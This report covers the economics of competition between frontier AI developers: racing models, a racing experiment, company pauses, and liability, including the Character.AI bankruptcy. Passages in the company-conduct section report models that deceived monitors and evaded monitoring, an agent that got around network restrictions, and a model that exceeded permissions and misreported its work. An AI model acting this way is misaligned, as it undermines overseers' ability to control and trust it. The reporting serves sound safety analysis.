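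*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race riskier. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, even though they expect building it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would also hurt a firm that stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

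The number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power help. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Cutting the computing power of two or three leading developers could therefore make their systems more dangerous.

### What a month of delay is worth

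Gan asks how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of every developer.

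Greater capability and rapid progress both make AI more dangerous, but safety research reduces the danger from each. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Gan measures this benefit as *V*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period). Lowering this hazard by 1% raises every developer's expected value by about 1%.

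Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. A month's delay is then worth *V* to each of them and costs *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount later income. Nobody falls behind, so nobody's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership changes. The developers gain from waiting if

*V* ≥ *r*

A developer that waits alone lowers only the danger from its own models. With *N* equal developers, that is one *N*th of the total, so the month is worth *V*/*N*. The developer still loses *r*, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. *κ* measures how much a head start matters. If it is 7.5% a month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. When all the developers are level, falling a month behind reduces a developer's chance of winning by a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*. The prize makes up a share *π* of what the industry is worth, so the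 developer loses *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its own value. It waits only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

or, multiplying both sides by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan assumes three developers, an *r* of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of 0.5. A developer that waits a month alone then loses 2.75% of its value, 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning. Because it counts only a third of the danger it removes, it will wait only if *V* is at least three times that loss, or 8.25%. Under a common rule, *V* needs to be only 0.25% for developers to wait.

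The difference has two causes: the contest for the prize and the danger that falls on rivals (the hazard externality). The table shows what happens when either or both are absent.

| Forces at work | *V* needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
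| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which is 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. Its share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including the gain from winning the prize, were three times as large.

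On these figures, making each developer count its rivals' losses as well as its own would remove the hazard externality, but the contest would still leave a 33% chance of catastrophe. For liability to slow a racing developer to the pace of the common rule, the developer would have to count about 33 times its own loss. No court could collect that much, because in this model the developer already loses everything it has in a catastrophe.

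### What slows the race and what doesn't

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, which is closer to the slowdown Amodei wants. Under this rule, developers would use 7.7% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. The extra year would remove 28 of the 69 points.

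Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one developer cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

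According to the Harris School of Public Policy account, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With Gan's figures, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown.

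More safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset part of the gain by going faster. In Gan's model, when every developer's share of computing power devoted to safety rises from 5% to 25%, developers put all the rest into capability and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if developers kept to the same speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

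On this basis, Gan assesses the companies' September 2026 safety commitments, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it can reduce the danger by improving safety but will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speeding up. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but leave each company free to choose its speed. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

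Open publication has a much larger effect in theory. If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up all the others, so each would bear all the danger that its research added to its own future. With both forces gone, developers would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

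In practice, developers publish later and less completely than Gan's model assumes. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start, and keeping research secret gives developers a reason to race again. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign developers could use the findings. The result therefore doesn't show that releasing today's open models slows any developer down.

Adding developers makes the race faster. Two developers would spend 11% of their computing power on capability and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. Gan gives each new developer its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among all developers. Both find that more developers mean more danger, so the result depends less on either assumption.

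### Assumed numbers and missing losses

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose *κ* so that racing developers would use 50% of their computing power on capability. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race this hard, but it can't show that they do.

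If Gan instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 4%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality matters slightly more. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make developers spend more than half their computing power on capability, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

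The benefit of waiting also depends on the model's assumption that a year of safety research removes about 64% of all the danger that lies ahead. Gan chose this rate so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development.

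A less patient industry would also choose a faster common rule. The developers in Gan's model discount the future at 3% a year, which is low for companies in a risky business. At 9%, their common rule would be the 55-month path in the table, which has a 12% chance of catastrophe.

The model leaves out the public's losses, which would justify an even slower common rule, and what people would gain from having better AI sooner, which would justify a faster one. It therefore doesn't show that 69 months is the right length for society.

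### When rivals can see and respond

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and can see what the other is doing. Under those conditions, firms that care only about profit can hold back without a government rule if the danger is great enough.

Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of a firm's top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only once either firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*.

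Suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and safety advances at half of top speed. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster is the same however far the technology is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 10% = 5% a year

If the annual risk is below 5%, both firms consider the extra growth worth the danger, and they can't sustain a shared slowdown. Above 5%, both would rather move only as fast as safety allows, and they can because each expects the other to hold back too.

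Racing can still happen when the risk is between 5% and 10%. A leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its own profit growth of

(1 − *g*) × *α* = 0.5 × 20% = 10% a year

At a risk of 7%, each firm holds back if it expects the other to hold back, but races if it expects the other to race. Both can get stuck racing even though they would prefer that both held back. Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

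Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. If safety advanced at 90% of top speed, the two limits would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%. But a leader that starts far ahead of safety keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research led developers to speed up.

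Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm learns of its rival's progress only when a new model comes out, six months after the rival built it. A firm that secretly goes from half speed to full speed can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Restraint holds despite any delay if the annual risk is above 10%, and fails even with full openness if the risk is below 5%. Between 5% and 10%, it holds only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay, so the companies have a reason to let them in.

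The same economists' *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies slow detection further in a separate model. Each of two firms develops at full speed until it decides to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where more progress adds more risk than profit. A firm can safely stop first at that point, because its rival then has no reason to continue.

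If news that one firm has stopped reaches its rival too slowly, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. Both may then race endlessly, which makes a disaster certain. The delay that makes this possible depends on the model's assumptions. In one example with a very high risk of disaster, if the model's rates are read as yearly, endless racing becomes a possible outcome only when the news takes more than 15 years on average.

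Doubt about the rival is a more serious obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that a firm is reckless and will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, they always race to disaster. With more trust, they may either stop together or race, and with high trust, two sensible firms are unlikely to race endlessly.

A modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse, though only at certain levels of trust, and a larger one can then help. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the sensible type. The firms can stop together if news about a rival takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm can risk stopping first and waiting for the other to follow.

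### When a larger disaster doesn't deter

Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back when the danger is great. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy first. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, considers two players in a winner-takes-all race. Let *q* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* its value to the winner (a different quantity from Gan's *V*), *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The expected results are

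- Deploying first: *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *q*) × *D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever the chance that the system is safe (*q*) times its value (*V*) is greater than the cost of deploying it (*I*). Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, is worth $100 billion and costs $10 billion to deploy, and a catastrophe would cost each player $2 trillion. A player that deploys first expects to lose $120 billion, but one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose $200 billion. Both therefore hurry to deploy, even though each expects to lose money by doing so. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens it, because more deployments become loss-making while the gain from going first stays the same.

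The loss cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy, because neither player would lose anything if neither deployed. With the same figures, a player should go first only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to deploy if it holds back. If the catastrophe would cost each player $20 trillion, that threshold rises to 96%. A larger disaster therefore deters deployment unless each player is almost sure that the other will deploy.

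Tan defends the assumption by limiting his analysis to the end of a race already under way, when a rival speeds up by default. He notes that cooperation can be stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins, if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. His result is therefore best read as a warning about what happens once developers no longer trust each other.

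A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 85% chance, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the most worried developer may be the most eager to race. Racing could make the world safer if the developer is right about its rival, but two developers can each believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them would be wrong.

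One of Tan's two remedies is a deposit that a developer must pay before deployment and loses if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the deposit has to be twice *D*, or $4 trillion in the example, to make the developer count both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could pay a sum equal to the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. In the equation, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description requires, $400 billion would have the same effect.

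The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received half, nobody would gain by going first. In the example, the loser's share would have to be at least 49% to prevent every deployment that leaves the two players worse off in total, so a small share would do little. Tan also expects a small disaster to have little effect on the race, because the prize would be as large as before. Monitoring could calm developers while neither was close to finishing, but it might make them rush once one learned that the other was nearly done.

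### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The models differ most in what a rival does after a developer slows down. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, while in Gan's the rivals keep to a speed chosen in advance. Only Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and change course. Real developers can do this to some extent, since they release new AI models every few months and can pause a training run, but contracts for computing power make a long pause expensive.

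Gan's model differs less from Fudenberg and Koh's on the effect of danger than it seems to. In Gan's model too, greater danger makes a month's delay more valuable, and developers would slow down if the prize stayed the same. But each time Gan changes the assumed danger in his main comparison, he also resets the strength of the contest so that developers still spend 50% of their computing power on capability. To find out whether a frightening discovery would slow real developers, we would need to know how they value a head start. Gan infers that value from an assumed speed instead of measuring it.

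The models also differ on openness, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and usually safer in Fudenberg and Koh's, partly because they involve different kinds of information. Developers have a reason to take risks when they learn that a rival is close behind, but a reason to keep to an agreed pace when they learn that a rival has done so. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company was respecting a limit without revealing how good its unreleased AI systems were, though this is hard when the limit applies to capability itself.

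Customers have little influence in any of these races. Competition made Tsoy's travel agencies safer because unsafe chatbots lost them business, whereas a team in a race wins by being first. The better description depends on the kind of harm, because customers notice a chatbot's bad advice but can't tell which of two models is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

These models leave out the public's losses, and that omission matters most when the danger to the companies is small. In the example with limits of 5% and 10%, two firms facing a 4% annual risk would both rather race. An agreement to slow down would make them worse off, however many other people the disaster would harm.

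## What experiments and company conduct show about competition and safety

The formal models assume that developers calculate exactly what speed is worth to them. People may not behave that way, so two researchers had volunteers play a simplified AI race for money and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Resignations, paused training runs and a cancelled release at the leading developers that year also show how real companies act when a rival is close behind.

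### An AI race for a £2 prize

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

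Players also earned more points in each round by choosing Unsafe. Against a rival who chose Safe, they earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

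The table shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on, and what each player in a pair could expect to earn over nine rounds if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both are always Safe | Points if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Racing didn't reduce a pair's average payoff at 10%, but it eliminated almost all of it at 90%, where players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The researchers, who added the 10% group later, had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

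One reason may be that choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds carried only a 10% risk, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Against a rival who always chose Safe, that one choice was enough to win by half a step, and it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The estimates imply that a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. If companies respond to each other in the same way, they could copy a rival's visible restraint as well as its recklessness.

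The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, falling one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The result was barely statistically significant, and only in the version of the analysis that accounted for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

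### Why players are not companies

The biggest difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so a selfish developer has even less reason to be careful than the players had. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 would not gamble with a stranger's life. A developer that lets a rival win could also suffer from the rival's disaster, whereas the loser in the game was safe from any setback. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

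Every player also had a rival, so there was no comparison group without rivals, and nobody can tell how many of the Unsafe choices came from competition and how many from the higher pay in each round. The players knew the exact risk, which no developer does. They also decided alone within two minutes, without a board, lawyers or a safety team.

### Signs of pressure

Some employees say that competition affects safety. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Another insider, quoted by Fortune (2026) a day earlier, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure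 and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear resembles Tan's saviour premium, in which a developer hurries because it trusts itself more than its rival.

These people know their companies well, but they may not be typical. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity, so it may attract people who worry about AI more than most. None of these three statements identifies a particular test that a company skipped to keep up with competitors.

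Axios spoke to more than two dozen people and reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The most advanced models reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

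That fear is about what executives might do, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what they have done. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

Developers may not lose much by keeping a model unreleased, either, because they can still use it internally to get ahead. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to sell.

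The clearest case of a rival gaining from another company's refusal came early in the year, when Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. The Pentagon stopped using them and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The dispute was about how a customer could use the models, not how well Anthropic had tested them, but it shows how quickly a competitor can win a contract after another company refuses a customer's terms.

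### What restraint cost

In April, Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, to the public until it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities. It gave up general sales even though a competitor was close behind. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model but planned to offer it only to a small set of companies. OpenAI apparently didn't plan to use Anthropic's delay to sell more widely.

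OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. It stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, on the models it meant to release next, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source said the break-in had started a broader shift in how developers thought about building larger models safely.

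Anthropic did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's statement, it had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

A pause led to tighter security during the training of OpenAI's Astra, but the company still released the model on 3 September, 27 days after deciding that it might have critical hacking abilities. At first, only trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was also better at avoiding monitoring.

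An accident also preceded the September pause. On the 20th, an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company lost research time and computing power, but it kept its current sales because ChatGPT stayed online.

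OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI's 11-day pause probably had little to do with this, because such models usually take months to develop. But a company that pauses still loses time while its competitors release models they were already developing.

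OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests, not because the model had caused an accident. The company had planned to release it in October, but in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model to sell. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI kept refining the underlying model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models.

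This is better evidence of restraint than the two pauses, although OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after a summer of accidents. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would protect strangers at its own expense, because the same tests might have stopped a company that cared only about its customers. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The tests also revealed a commercial trade-off. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which customers value, but that persistence can also lead a model to exceed the limits set for it.

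Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to attribute to an accident. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but there was outside pressure. He announced it six days after the Axios report, in an essay asking Congress for rules that would slow his competitors too.

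Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks would produce roughly as much progress on such tasks as 12 weeks did the year before.

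Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. The delay has not ended, so it is still unknown whether competitors will gain from it.

### What would reveal the effect of rivals

A company's conduct can't show what it would have done without rivals. Without close rivals, OpenAI might have paused for three months instead of two weeks, or it might not have paused at all, because customers worried about safety would have had no competitor to switch to. Comparing the two companies in August doesn't show the effect of competition either, because both faced much the same competition. Their responses probably differed for other reasons, such as the break-in.

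The public record is also selective, because companies announce their pauses but outsiders rarely learn when a manager cuts a test short. Both companies were preparing to sell shares for much of this period and had reason to look careful. They have also asked for common rules, and saying that acting alone is expensive helps their case.

Better evidence would come from figures collected over several years, such as the share of each developer's computing power that goes to safety. If that share fell whenever a competitor caught up, while the models remained about equally dangerous, competition would be the likely cause.

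In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said it would not bill customers for this, so it bears the cost. The figure does not measure safety's share of OpenAI's total computing power. If the monitored work used a quarter of that total, the monitoring would add only 5%. A single estimate from one company also can't show whether spending on safety rises or falls as competitors get closer.

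Testing time before release would be another useful measure. If a developer tested its models for 60 days when its nearest competitor was six months behind, but for only 30 days when the gap was one month, that would suggest competitive pressure, unless better tools had made the tests faster. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now recognise tests more often, so a test of the same length may reveal less than it used to.

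Astra's 27 days run from OpenAI's discovery of a possible danger, not from the start of testing, so they don't fill this gap. Developers could supply better records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If every developer published such documents with dates, outsiders could compare the time each one spent on safety with how close its nearest competitor was.

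Even then, a close race might coincide with more dangerous models, which need more testing anyway. Researchers could separate these effects by looking for events that change a developer's lead without changing its models, such as a government decision to restrict one company's model. Investors and executives were already complaining about ad hoc decisions of this kind in June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If the other developers spent longer testing models they had already built after such a decision, that would be good evidence that competition had been shortening their tests.

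## Whether companies could pay for a catastrophe, and what insurance can add

Courts can order a developer to pay for all the harm it causes, but they can't collect more than the developer has. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof. If it loses a lawsuit, its owners lose no more than the company is worth, and the victims bear the rest of the harm.

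The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company unable to pay in full for the harm it causes takes too little care, because it ignores losses beyond its assets. It is also too willing to take up dangerous activities, and it has little reason to buy enough insurance, which would mostly pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear.

### A company worth $800 billion

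Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a 1% chance this year of causing a disaster that costs outsiders $5 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. The developer could pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but not for the $5 trillion disaster, which would cost about a third as much as the pandemic.

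Halving the risk would lower it by half a percentage point, which is worth $25 billion to society (0.5% of $5 trillion) but at most $4 billion to the developer (0.5% of $800 billion). The developer therefore turns down any such measure that costs between $4 billion and $25 billion, even if every victim sues and every court gets the facts right.

Developers have even less incentive to limit the damage from a disaster than to prevent one. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and an emergency system would cut its cost from $5 trillion to $1 trillion without making it less likely. The system would be worth $40 billion to society but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt in either case.

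Developers can have a reason to spend more on precautions under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a court would find it careless to refuse the measure that halves the risk. Under negligence, a developer that skips it faces a 1% chance of losing $800 billion, an expected loss of $8 billion. If it buys the measure, it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it would pay up to $8 billion, twice as much as under strict liability. Shavell's analysis includes this advantage of negligence, which lends some support to Ramakrishnan's side of the dispute with Weil. But the advantage applies only to precautions that a court would recognise as reasonable, and the developer would still not buy measures costing between $8 billion and $25 billion.

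The victims might not receive $800 billion either. A company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect it to earn, and a disaster could destroy those profits. The owners could lose their whole investment while the victims collected a small fraction of its value.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

This happened on a small scale on 12 October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. When it filed, it estimated its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and its liabilities in the same range, Mint reported.

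Families had sued over harm to their children, including two suicides to which they said Character.AI's chatbots had contributed. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reported that the company had reached preliminary settlements with five families. Google, which had licensed the company's technology, was also a party. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent* reported that by mid-October the January settlements were not final and nobody had paid the families. The amounts are not public.

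Character.AI faced pending lawsuits from Kentucky, which accused it of preying on children, and Pennsylvania, which sued after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In all, 46 states and territories were investigating the company. It was negotiating a settlement with the states and hoped to resolve all the claims through the bankruptcy.

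The company had other problems besides the claims. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it attributed to legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent. At that rate, $50 million would last about six months even if it paid victims nothing. Its founders had left for Google in 2024. But the claims made a rescue harder. Before the bankruptcy, the company's investment banker approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but not the lawsuits and investigations, according to the National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026).

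Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the technology. It paid $5.5 million and a refundable $2 million deposit in September, and would pay the remaining $12.5 million on completion, according to Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026). Disney would take on none of the debts or lawsuits.

Disney had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Infobae puts the cost of the hiring at $60 million, which may be the figure for one year. Either way, Disney was paying much more for the staff than for the licence, and that money goes to the employees, not the company's creditors. The law professor John Newman told Infobae that decades of corporate law exist to stop a buyer from taking a company's assets and leaving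 its liabilities behind, but that those protections weren't designed for this form of deal.

In a similar, earlier deal, Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion for a licence in 2024 and hired its founders. Two years later, Character.AI had at most $100 million. A company's value when it causes harm can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will have left when victims seek compensation.

The court approved rules for the sale on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). State attorneys general asked the judge to stop the Disney deal, arguing that Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began (Archer, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*, 2026). The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

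On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new company called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million, and that Disney would get its licence for $20 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that neither sale was final and that the court would hold a hearing on 7 December. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. What the families and states will receive is still unknown.

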